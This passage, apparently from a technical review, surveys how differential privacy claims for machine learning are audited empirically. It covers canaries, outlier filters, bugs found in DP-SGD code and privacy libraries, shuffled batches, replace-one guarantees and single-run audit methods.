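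Test accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points in nearly every experiment. The main exception was a network trained on the Purchase records, which lost 4.6 points at an epsilon of 10. That network also still had some measurable leakage. Its Gaussian bound fell from 2.05 to 1.28 when half the models were used only to choose the threshold.

The unfiltered values are the least reliable part of the comparison because they come from uncorrected thresholds and an assumed Gaussian curve. For ClipBKD on CIFAR-10, setting aside half the models and using the direct formula reduces the unfiltered bound from 2.93 to 0.25. The filtered bound is zero with either method. A zero from so few models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because with 200 of each kind and a threshold fixed in advance, even a perfect attack on an algorithm with an epsilon of about 1.4 would typically give a bound near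 zero. A larger MNIST audit, with 500 models of each kind and a blank canary, supports the main finding more strongly. In that audit, the filter lowered the uncorrected bound from 4.01 to 0.09.

### Real protection or a blind spot?

The filter probably protects the records it removes, because a record dropped early contributes to few updates and later training tends to obscure its effect. Some other defences, such as HAMP, only disguise the model's confidence. An attack that uses only predicted labels identified 28.5 percent of the inserted records against HAMP, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The same attack identified 0.95 percent against the filter without any added noise. Modi and colleagues also checked whether removing outliers exposed the records that remained. They audited every MNIST training image, and the most exposed one gave a lower bound on epsilon of zero once they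 used separate models to choose the threshold.

The drawback of this protection is that it comes from not learning unusual examples. In a version of MNIST where 0.5 percent of each class had an atypical colour, the filter removed all of those images. When these images made up a quarter of each class, it removed about 4 percent of them.

Alternatively, the true epsilon may still be high, and a cleverer canary would reveal it. Such a canary would have to influence the model strongly without being among the most extreme records. Modi and colleagues tried to build one by repeatedly adjusting an MNIST image with a wrong label. Their objective favoured images compatible with that label and penalized gradients above the filter's cut-off. Before they optimized the image to evade the filter, the filter caught it after about six passes. The best setting delayed this to about 17 passes out of 100, but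 the filter caught every version before the end.

Adjusting the image to evade the filter for longer also made it a weaker canary. The lower bound on epsilon fell from 2.45 for the original image to 1.96 for the adjusted one without the filter, and from 0.65 to zero with it. This is a limited test of what a determined attacker could do, because the search took only 50 steps and used the loss on the untrained network as a stand-in for how detectable the canary would be after training.

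Gradient canaries got past the filter easily. In one test, Modi and colleagues inserted 500 copies of a gradient just below the cut-off and obtained a bound of 27.26 with or without the filter. In another, they inserted 500 gradients of size 1 and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled exactly. The filter removed only the first group, so nothing cancelled the second, and the bound rose from 4.43 to 27.26. These bounds are for hundreds of records inserted together, so they don't contradict a theoretical epsilon of 10 for one record or show that a single record leaks much. They show that the filter can increase leakage when an attacker knows its settings. An attempt to imitate the cancelling attack with real inputs failed because the inputs' gradients could not be kept at the right size throughout training.

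The evidence supports a narrow version of the first explanation, namely that the filter makes conspicuous inputs much harder to detect in the final model. It gives little reason to believe that the true epsilon is near zero, because epsilon covers every dataset, including ones designed to defeat the filter. For example, an auditor could put 500 decoys in the canary's class, in the runs both with and without the canary. If the decoys always scored higher than the canary, the filter would remove only decoys in its 100 passes and never reach the canary. The two sets of runs would still differ by a single record, as the definition requires. However, controlling the decoys' gradients might be as difficult as it was in the cancelling attack.

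## Can an audit show that a claimed epsilon is wrong?

An audit gives strong evidence that a claimed epsilon is wrong when its lower bound is above the claimed value. Suppose a developer claims an epsilon of 1, and an audit at 95 percent confidence gives a lower bound of 3 at the same δ. If the claim were true, the audit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of giving a lower bound above 1. Most audits of finished models give a lower bound far below the theoretical epsilon, which leaves open whether the guarantee holds.

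A bound of 0.5 would not confirm the claim, since a better canary or test might give a higher bound. A bound above the claimed epsilon refutes the claim only if the two datasets are neighbours in the sense that the claim uses and the distinguisher uses only what the adversary in the proof can see. Even then, the audit doesn't show whether the mistake is in the code, in the proof or in the match between them.

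### Noise too small by a factor of 4,096

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used an audit to refute a published claim about Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD whose developers had released their code. In every layer of the network, the method clips the layer's input and the error signal that passes back through the layer. Together, these limits cap the length of each record's gradient in that layer. The developers reported 98.9 percent accuracy on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.21 and a δ of 10⁻⁵, which beat the previous best result by a factor of 30.

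The canary was an MNIST test image with a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. Tramèr and colleagues tried 25 images, training 1,000 models with each, and kept the image that gave the largest bound. They trained another 2,000 models to choose a threshold for the loss. Then they discarded these models and trained 200,000 new ones, half of them with the canary. The loss fell below the threshold in 4,922 of the 100,000 runs with the canary and in 174 of the 100,000 without it. If epsilon were 0.21, a test with 174 false positives could have had only about 216 true positives.

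The resulting lower bound on epsilon was 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value, with a failure probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰. The image and the threshold were chosen without using the final models, so selection bias cannot explain the result.

Tramèr and colleagues call the number of models "absurd" and estimate that 1,000, trained in about eight GPU hours, would have been enough to reject the claim at 99 percent confidence. At the observed rates, 500 models of each kind would typically give 25 true positives and one false positive, which yields a lower bound of about 0.6. Refuting a claimed epsilon as small as this paper's takes much less compute than refuting a claim of 8.

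The error arose because the code averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's gradient by 4,096 before clipping instead of after. One image could still change the batch gradient by the full clipping limit, but the code scaled the noise for a change 4,096 times smaller. The bound of 2.79 understates how badly this broke the guarantee, because a canary whose gradient reached the clipping limit would have been much easier to detect than a mislabelled digit.

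A check that needs no training runs would have caught the error. If one record can change the batch gradient by at most s, a batch of B records cannot have a gradient longer than B·s. The original code failed this test. It passed with the correct value of s, but the extra noise made the model significantly less accurate. The developers accepted the finding and began to correct the noise. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes.

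### Faults planted on purpose

In *Tight Auditing*, Nasr and colleagues put known faults into DP-SGD code to see which ways of computing the lower bound would reveal them. The claimed epsilon was 1.27 for each program. The auditor inserted a gradient canary into every batch and calculated the bound for a single step.

One program clipped the average gradient of the batch instead of each record's gradient, so a single very large gradient could dominate the average. Every method detected this fault. The lower bound on epsilon was above 35 with a Gaussian trade-off curve, but without one the bounds stayed below 10, which might suggest that the program still offered some privacy.

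Another program could start its random number generator from only 100 different seeds, so the noise was always one of 100 fixed vectors. The official DP-SGD example for Google's JAX library once had a similar error and reused a seed for different groups of parameters. Anyone who can list the 100 vectors can subtract each one from the noisy sum and look for a result that fits, so little privacy remains. The dot-product score doesn't use this weakness. The audit detected the error when it used the Gaussian curve or the Katz-log interval of Lu and colleagues, but missed it when it used the direct formula with either Clopper–Pearson or Bayesian limits. Because the noise in this program isn't Gaussian, the Gaussian bound proves a violation but doesn't measure its size.

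Noise slightly below its stated level was the hardest fault to detect. It can arise when several machines each add noise to their own average gradient and the program combines the results. An audit using the Gaussian curve detected the fault at a true epsilon of 1.57, while the other methods missed it even at 2.17. At a δ of 10⁻⁵, the noise is about 17 percent too small at the first value and 38 percent too small at the second.

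A per-step audit can miss errors in the sampling code and the accountant. Suppose a faulty sampler picks some records with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01. Each step would pass the audit, yet over a long run the epsilon for those records could roughly double. A program that trains for more steps than the accountant counts would also pass.

### Checking libraries with the noise frozen

An audit that only compares a program's outputs can show that something is wrong, but not where. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere and colleagues look inside the program instead. Their tool, Re:cord-play, relies on a property of correct code, which is that private data can influence the rest of the program only through the routines that add noise. The check has three steps:

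1. Run the program on a dataset D. Record every call to a noise-adding routine, with its input, its noisy output and its declared sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the input.
2. Run the program on a neighbouring dataset D′, but make each routine return the output recorded in step 1.
3. Compare the two runs. The inputs to each routine may differ by no more than the declared sensitivity, and everything that should be independent of the data must be identical.

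Freezing the noise removes chance from the comparison, so two runs on a table of about 200 records can expose an error. The check has no confidence level and gives no empirical epsilon. If the auditor doesn't trust a noise-adding routine, an extended version of the tool runs that routine many times on its two recorded inputs, estimates its privacy loss distribution and composes the results. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole program.

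Cebere and colleagues report 13 privacy violations from an audit of 12 open-source libraries, mostly in tools for regression or synthetic data. In IBM's Diffprivlib, linear regression calculated a sensitivity from each feature's lower limit and ignored the upper one, so a feature that ranged from 0 to 10 could receive no noise. The Private-PGM package set one algorithm's sensitivity to half its true value, although the original research code had the right value. The MOSTLY AI data generator ran two private routines on the same column and counted the privacy loss from only one. Another bug, in SmartNoise SQL, made the accountant overestimate the privacy loss, which reduces accuracy but doesn't weaken privacy.

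The tool found no violations in the DP-SGD libraries JAX-Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy, but it found one in Opacus, Meta's DP-SGD library for PyTorch. Opacus uses the exact number of training records to scale its updates, and that number is itself private if neighbouring datasets differ by one record.

A clean result from this tool is also weak evidence, because the tool examines only the datasets and execution paths that the auditor tries, and developers have to mark by hand which values should stay the same. A reported difference is much stronger evidence, since it points to a specific line where data affect something they shouldn't. But the difference may have little effect on the output, so it doesn't by itself show how large the true epsilon is.

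### Shuffled batches

A claimed epsilon can also be wrong when the code works as intended, because the proof describes a different procedure. In the most common case, developers use the shortcut mentioned earlier of shuffling the dataset and cutting it into equal batches, but report the epsilon for Poisson sampling.

Shuffling can leak more for two reasons. With 100 batches per pass through the data, Poisson sampling leaves a given record out of the pass about 37 percent of the time, while shuffling includes it exactly once. Shuffling also makes the batches equal in size, so the total contribution of the other records no longer varies with how many were chosen.

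Annamalai, Balle and colleagues measured the difference in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, presented in 2026. They started with a simplified algorithm that trains no network and only publishes a noisy sum for each batch. In their worst case, every ordinary record contributes −1 and the canary contributes +1. In runs without the canary, an empty record contributing 0 replaces it to keep the batches the same size. This version of the game matches the guarantee for adding or removing a record.

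With B records in a batch, the sum before noise is −B in every batch except one. The exceptional batch sums to −B + 2 with the canary and −B + 1 without it, but the distinguisher doesn't know which batch it is. They therefore have to average over all T positions. If $u_t$ is the noisy sum of batch t plus B, the likelihood ratio for one pass through the data is

$$\Lambda = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{(2u_t-2)/\sigma^2}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{(u_t-\frac12)/\sigma^2}} .$$

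When training makes several passes over the data, the distinguisher multiplies the ratios from each pass. With one pass, 100 batches and σ = 1, a billion simulated trials gave a lower bound on epsilon of 4.01, whereas accounting that assumes Poisson sampling gives an epsilon of 0.73.

Annamalai and colleagues then ran the simplified algorithm with 101 combinations of noise, batch count and number of passes from two papers on private image and language models. Shuffling leaked substantially more than the claimed epsilon in about two-thirds of them. The table shows the largest gap for each dataset:

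| Dataset | Claimed epsilon | Lower bound with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (conversations) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Places-365 (photographs of scenes) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 6.24 | 6.39 |

These bounds refute the claims as worst-case guarantees, because the proof for DP-SGD allows an adversary to choose all the gradients. They don't show that the published models leak this much about real sentences or photographs. Annamalai and colleagues don't distinguish between the two when they describe the results as leakage observed from those models.

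They also audited real training on 10,000 pictures of T-shirts and trousers from Fashion-MNIST. The auditor saw every update and inserted the canary gradient. In each batch without the canary or the empty record, the auditor also replaced one ordinary gradient with its opposite. With batches of 100 and a million trials, the lower bounds for claimed epsilons of 1, 2 and 4 were 3.46, 4.66 and 5.78. The bounds came from uncorrected thresholds, but with so many trials the resulting bias is far too small to explain a bound of 3.46 for a claim of 1. With batches of 1,000, they found only small gaps between the bounds and the claims, and only in some settings.

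The auditor needed the opposing gradients to show that the claimed epsilon was wrong. When the auditor inserted only the canary gradient, as in most earlier audits, every lower bound stayed below the claimed epsilon.

An audit can refute the claimed sampling method before it refutes the claimed epsilon. In an experiment with a CIFAR-10 network, the error rates after 1,000 training runs were already lower than the trade-off curve for Poisson sampling permits, which proved that the program wasn't sampling as stated. The same rates were still compatible with an epsilon of 1 at a δ of 10⁻⁵, which took 10,000 runs to contradict.

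Faulty shuffling can leak even more. Some programs shuffle only within a small buffer, and others form the batches first and then shuffle their order, so neighbouring records always stay together. On the Purchase records, at a claimed epsilon of 0.1, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.09 for proper shuffling, 0.29 with a buffer of 1,000 records, and 1.00 when the batches were formed first. In a search of public code for ordinary, non-private training, 2.6 percent of the matching files formed the batches first.

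Nobody has yet proved a tight upper bound on epsilon for DP-SGD with shuffling, so developers who shuffle have no tight epsilon to report. The audits of the simplified algorithm matched lower bounds that other researchers had calculated, which suggests that those bounds may be close to the true epsilon.

### Replacing a record

Most libraries calculate epsilon for adding or removing a record, which hides whether someone is in the data. A hospital may care more about hiding a patient's diagnosis when everyone already knows the patient took part. An attacker then has to distinguish two datasets that differ only in the patient's diagnosis, which means replacing a record instead of adding or removing one.

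*Beyond Membership* (2026) audits this situation with pairs of canaries whose gradients point in opposite directions. One gradient is C at a single parameter, and the other is −C at the same parameter. Swapping the canaries moves the sum of gradients twice as far as adding or removing one, so μ doubles if the canary is in every batch. In the earlier table of Gaussian guarantees, at a δ of 10⁻⁵, a μ of 1 gave an epsilon of 4.4 and a μ of 2 gave 10.0. A developer who reports an epsilon of 4.4 may therefore guarantee only an epsilon of 10 for the diagnosis.

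In the worst case, where all other records had zero gradients, 25,000 runs of 500 steps each gave lower bounds that were above the epsilon for adding or removing a record and close to the correct epsilon for replacing one. This held whether the canary was in every batch or had a 25 or 6 percent chance of being in each one.

The attack also works with real inputs in some models. The researchers fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, training 2,500 models for each audit. They replaced a picture with a crafted one, changed only its label, or swapped in another natural picture chosen for its opposing gradient. All three changes gave bounds above the add-or-remove epsilon when the sampling probability was high. Changing the label is closest to the hospital's problem. For networks trained from scratch on the Purchase records, the bounds exceeded that epsilon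 only with gradient canaries, not with input canaries.

The audit refutes the common assumption that the stated epsilon also covers replacing a record. It doesn't refute the accountant, whose epsilon covers only adding or removing one. A developer can avoid the problem by running an accountant designed for replacement. Doubling epsilon and increasing δ by the group privacy formula is also valid but gives a looser guarantee.

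### Dividing by a private number

The scaling problem in Opacus affects more than one library. Wang, Cui and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) that the usual proof covers the noisy sum of gradients, but many programs publish that sum divided by a batch size. Dividing by a fixed constant is harmless post-processing. But if the program divides by the expected batch size, Nq, adding a record to a dataset of N records changes the divisor. If it divides by the actual batch size, the divisor changes whenever the batch includes the new record.

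The change looks negligible. With N = 1,000, one extra record makes the noise in each parameter about 0.1 percent smaller. But the noise shrinks in every parameter at once, and an observer can combine them all. Suppose every record is in every batch, so that the observer can calculate the gradient sum for each dataset and subtract it. Distinguishing the two noise levels from n parameters is then about as hard as distinguishing two bell curves with

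$$\mu \approx \frac{\sqrt{2n}}{N} .$$

For 1,000 records and a network with 500,000 parameters, this gives a μ of 1 from a single step, or an epsilon of 4.4 at a δ of 10⁻⁵. Adding more noise doesn't help, because the observer is measuring the noise itself. With 50,000 records, μ is only 0.02 per step, but it reaches 1 after 2,500 steps.

Wang and colleagues derive new guarantees for a single step and show that these weaken as the number of parameters grows, while the guarantee for the noisy sum does not. In one of their examples, a test with a false negative rate of 50 percent must have a false positive rate above 40 percent under the old analysis, but the new guarantee allows a rate below 20 percent. The guess "present" could therefore be more than 2.5 times as common with the record as without it, whereas the old limit was less than 1.25 times. A weaker guarantee doesn't always mean a larger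 leak, because the proof may be loose. But when every record is in every batch, the new analysis is exact for each pair of datasets, so the old guarantee is in fact violated.

They also audited single steps from the code of four published methods, DP-SUR, DPSGD-HF, DP-FETA and PrivImage, the last three of which use Opacus. In all four, the measured leakage exceeded the guarantee for the noisy sum, and it grew with the number of parameters. The tests used small datasets because a tight audit with large datasets and realistic networks would have required too much computation. Earlier audits could not have found this problem because they examined the sum before the division. Even after the division, a dot product with a one-coordinate canary would probably miss it, because it uses only one parameter and ignores the noise in all the others.

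Researchers disagree about how much the Opacus bug matters for large datasets. Cebere and colleagues say the violation affects small datasets and fades as the number of records grows, and an earlier bug report took a similar view. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee can be much weaker even for large datasets. Rounding probably explains the disagreement. Opacus versions 1.5 and later round the expected batch size, which they use as the divisor, down to a whole number, so an extra record usually changes nothing. But at q = 0.01, going from 49,999 to 50,000 records raises the divisor from 499 to 500, a change of about one part in 500. Without rounding, the change would be about one part in 50,000. Few datasets are at such a boundary, but a differential privacy guarantee has to cover those too. A developer can remove the problem by using a fixed divisor that doesn't depend on the exact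 number of records.

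## What changes when many records are inserted into a single run?

Most of the audits so far needed hundreds or thousands of training runs, and few developers can afford to train a large model even twice. A one-run audit inserts many canaries into a single run and treats each as a separate trial. The trials share one model and one draw of the noise, so the auditor needs a different way to turn their results into a lower bound on epsilon.

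### One coin for each canary

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proposed the game that later one-run audits build on:

```
choose m canaries and the ordinary training data
for each canary: flip a fair coin, include the canary if heads
train once
score every canary
guess "present" for the highest scores and "absent" for the lowest
abstain on the canaries in between
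v = number of correct guesses, r = number of guesses made
```

The auditor abstains on middling scores because guesses about them are barely better than chance and would lower the average accuracy.

When δ is zero, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1+e^ε), the same limit that applies to a single coin. The total also obeys a limit:

$$\Pr[\text{at least } v \text{ of } r \text{ correct}] \le \Pr\!\left[\mathrm{Binomial}\!\left(r, \tfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}\right) \ge v\right].$$

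The auditor finds the epsilon at which the right-hand side equals 5 percent and reports it as a lower bound at 95 percent confidence. Suppose 90 of 100 guesses are correct. An auditor whose true accuracy was 83.6 percent would get 90 or more right 5 percent of the time, so the bound is ln(0.836/0.164), or about 1.6. Using the observed accuracy of 90 percent, without allowing for chance, would give ln 9, or about 2.2.

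If all r guesses are correct, the bound is roughly ln(r/3). A bound of 8 therefore requires about 9,000 correct guesses, which can all come from one model. The direct formula for repeated trials required 11,000 training runs of each kind.

### Why the proof survives dependent guesses

The guesses are not independent trials, partly because each canary changes the parameters used to compute the other canaries' gradients. The proof by Steinke and colleagues relies instead on the coins being independent.

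Suppose training has finished and the auditor has fixed every guess. Someone now reveals the coins one at a time. Before coin i is revealed, let P₁ be the probability of this exact output if the coin was heads, given the coins already revealed and averaged over those still hidden. Let P₀ be the same probability for tails. Each is an average over datasets, and the datasets pair off into neighbours that differ only in canary i, so P₁/P₀ is at most e^ε. Heads and tails were equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule

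$$\Pr[\text{coin } i \text{ is heads} \mid \text{output, earlier coins}] = \frac{P_1}{P_1+P_0} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

The same limit holds for tails. However the earlier coins landed, the next guess is right with at most this probability, and adding up the guesses gives the binomial limit. Only one coin changes at each step, so the auditor doesn't have to divide epsilon by the number of canaries, which would be necessary with several copies of one record.

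Dependence between guesses can still lead to few correct guesses, which weakens the bound. When δ is zero, though, dependence cannot make the bound fail too often, because no draw of noise can raise any guess's chance of being correct above the limit.

This argument fails when δ is positive, because δ exempts rare outputs from the limit. Steinke and colleagues describe a contrived algorithm that concentrates its exemptions in a few runs. With 100,000 canaries, 1,500 guesses and a δ of 10⁻⁵, it could reveal an extra 1.3 percent of the guessed coins in one run out of 20. There is no reason to expect DP-SGD to behave like this, but a proof that covers every algorithm has to allow for it. The general theorem therefore adds a term of at most 2mδ, and usually much less, to the failure probability.

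### The price in tightness

The bound is nearly tight for randomized response, an algorithm that publishes the result of each coin flip but reverses it with a fixed probability. If the true epsilon is 4 and an auditor makes 10,000 guesses and gets the expected number right, the bound is 3.87.

The lower bound is much looser for Gaussian noise, even when the scores are ideal. Steinke and colleagues considered 100,000 coins, each published as +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. The exact epsilon is 4.38 at a δ of 10⁻⁵. The best lower bound was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. Most of the gap comes from the accuracy of the guesses, since odds of about 20 to 1 of being correct correspond to an epsilon of only 3.0. The allowance for luck lowers the bound to 2.8, and the allowance for δ lowers it to 2.675. Guessing fewer coins would raise the accuracy, but both allowances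 would grow.

A one-run audit on CIFAR-10 inserted 5,000 gradient canaries into the training of a Wide ResNet, each at a different parameter, and used every update. At theoretical epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the lower bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, before any correction for choosing the number of guesses afterwards. At an epsilon of 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78 to 76 percent. The per-step audit in *Tight Auditing*, which used the same kind of canary and assumed a trade-off curve, had reached a lower bound of 5.80.

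When the canaries were ordinary or mislabelled images and the auditor saw only the finished model, the results were weaker and depended heavily on the number of canaries. Too few gave little statistical confidence, and Steinke and colleagues suggest that with too many, the network lacked the capacity to memorize them all. Adding ordinary training data also weakened this audit considerably, although it had made no difference to the audit with gradient canaries.

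### When canaries hide one another

In repeated trials, the distinguisher can know every record except the canary. A one-run auditor doesn't know how the other canaries' coins landed, so those canaries act as extra noise. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, call this interference and illustrate it with an algorithm that publishes only whether the number of heads is odd or even. Its epsilon is infinite because anyone who knew all the other coins could work out the last one, but the one-run auditor knows none of them and can do no better than chance.

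One-run audits face other obstacles besides interference. Keinan and colleagues also consider an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record. Its epsilon is infinite too, but the auditor learns the result of only one coin flip and must guess many to gain any confidence. Another algorithm publishes the whole dataset in 1 percent of runs and nothing in the rest, so a one-run audit has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing. With the right dataset and attack, the lower bound from repeated runs eventually approaches the true epsilon of any algorithm. Keinan and colleagues prove that, when δ is zero, the bound from a one-run audit does so only if the number of canaries exposed to nearly the full epsilon keeps growing as the auditor adds more.

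Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, treat each coin as one bit sent through a noisy channel. They prove that if the other coins influence a guess, its error rate stays above the minimum the privacy guarantee permits. They conclude that an audit with n canaries needs at least n independent sources of noise. DP-SGD adds separate noise to every parameter, so an audit of a network with a million parameters can use many one-coordinate canaries. An algorithm that publishes a single noisy average has only one source of noise, so its auditor has to run it repeatedly.

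That rule is too strict for an auditor who can abstain, an option that Xiang and colleagues' analysis leaves out. Keinan and colleagues audited DP-SGD with 1,000 parameters at a theoretical epsilon of 2, making 100 guesses each time. The average bound was 0.49 with one canary per parameter and 0.62 with eight. The auditor cannot tell apart the eight canaries that share a parameter, but an unusually high total there suggests that most of them are present. The auditor can then make all 100 guesses on the canaries at the dozen or so parameters with the most extreme totals. Adding more canaries per parameter eventually lowered the bound.

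Keinan and colleagues also let the auditor learn the true result of each coin after guessing it, so the auditor can subtract the known canaries from the total before the next guess. This is valid because the proof already treats the earlier coins as known. In a one-step version of DP-SGD, the ordinary audit got worse beyond five canaries per parameter, while the adaptive one kept improving. They have not yet tried the adaptive audit on a realistic training run.

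Real images cannot each have their own parameter, so the auditor can instead search for canaries that remain detectable when inserted together. The metagradient method described earlier is one way to optimize such a set of inputs.

### Larger bounds from the same run

The loss in the Gaussian example comes largely from describing the algorithm by a single pair of epsilon and delta. *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) tests a whole trade-off curve instead. The auditor assumes that the algorithm satisfies a particular curve, calculates how many correct guesses that curve allows, and rejects the curve if the observed count is higher.

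Xiang and colleagues reproduced the scaling error in Backpropagation Clipping described earlier, and trade-off curves also helped them detect it. Their audit refuted every claimed epsilon from 1 to 16, while the original one-run bound refuted only the smaller claims. However, their method assumes that the guesses are independent.

An auditor who uses a whole curve has to account for abstentions, because the most confident guesses are unusually accurate even when the program is private. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate the expected accuracy of the r highest-ranked guesses out of m. In the Gaussian example, this calculation raises the bound from 2.675 to about 4.1 for the same 1,439 correct guesses. Guessing all 100,000 coins and getting the expected 69 percent right would give a bound of about 4.3.

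Those two values are sound because every coin in the example has its own noise. The method can fail when the noise is dependent. Xiang and colleagues state a theorem that would rule this out, under which independent noise is the worst case for any algorithm with the same trade-off curve, but the theorem cannot be right in that generality. An algorithm that publishes every coin in 10 percent of runs and nothing otherwise satisfies differential privacy with an epsilon of 0 and a δ of 0.1. With 100 canaries, the auditor gets every guess right in at least 10 percent of runs, but under the theorem the chance would be 0.55¹⁰⁰, practically zero. An audit at 95 percent confidence would reject this true guarantee at least twice as often as it should. Auditors who use the method therefore need some reason to think the noise is independent across canaries, which they have with one-coordinate gradient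 canaries but not with input canaries.

Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, stop converting scores into guesses, since a guess records only which side of a threshold a score fell on. Each canary's score is the sum of its dot products over all T steps, divided by √T. If the clipping norm is 1 and the other records contribute nothing at the canary's parameter, the scores approximately follow

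$$\text{absent: } \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2), \qquad \text{present: } \mathcal{N}\big(q\sqrt{T},\ \sigma^2 + q(1-q)\big).$$

The auditor estimates the two means and two standard deviations from the scores, builds a joint 95 percent confidence region for them, and reports the smallest epsilon of any pair of curves in that region. With 5,000 canaries on CIFAR-10 and a theoretical epsilon of 8, this gave a lower bound of 6.65. On the same task, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method gave 4.70 and the original one-run audit gave 3.33, both after a correction for searching over thresholds. The new method did better with 100 canaries than either of the others did with almost 2,500.

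With the training settings Agrawal and colleagues list, even exact knowledge of both curves would give an epsilon of only about 7.5. Part of the remaining gap comes from the score, because the sum doesn't show which steps contributed to it.

They also planted three faults in programs that claimed an epsilon of 8:

| Program | True epsilon | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
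|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the clipping norm | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps as claimed | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the claimed sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

The original audit detected none of the three faults, the trade-off-curve audit detected two, and the Gaussian audit detected all three. The one-run score, unlike a per-step audit, covers all of training, including the number of steps and the sampling.

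The larger bounds depend on more assumptions. The canary's gradient must keep its full length throughout, which gradient canaries ensure but image canaries generally don't. Agrawal and colleagues compared the real scores with simulations that left out all other records, and the two matched except in the extreme tails, where scores were few. But an epsilon at a δ of 10⁻⁵ depends on those tails, so the auditor must assume that the noise is Gaussian, as in the earlier extrapolation from one pair of error rates. All three planted faults left the noise Gaussian, unlike the earlier fault with only 100 seeds. The confidence region that Agrawal and colleagues used is also only approximately valid, and only for large samples.

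### Between one run and thousands

An auditor who has enough compute for a few dozen or a few hundred runs can insert several random canaries into each, using the method of Pillutla and colleagues described earlier. The gain is larger when the tests on one model are less correlated. With 100 canaries, each model provides as much information as about nine independent trials if the correlation is 0.1, and about 50 if it is 0.01.

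*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes audits that need no extra training because, unlike the other methods, they don't require records to be included at random.

Repeated trials with a single record are still better when training takes little compute, as with logistic regression, or when the program publishes only a few noisy numbers and many canaries would interfere with each other. They are also needed to find out how exposed one particular record is, such as that of an unusual patient in a hospital's data. In a one-run audit, a single coin flip decides whether that patient's record is included, so the auditor gets only one guess about it, and one correct guess is not enough to support any bound at 95 percent confidence.

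Faults that appear only in some runs are another reason to repeat training. If a program omits its noise in one run out of 50, a one-run audit will usually test a run that included the noise. An auditor needs 149 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once.
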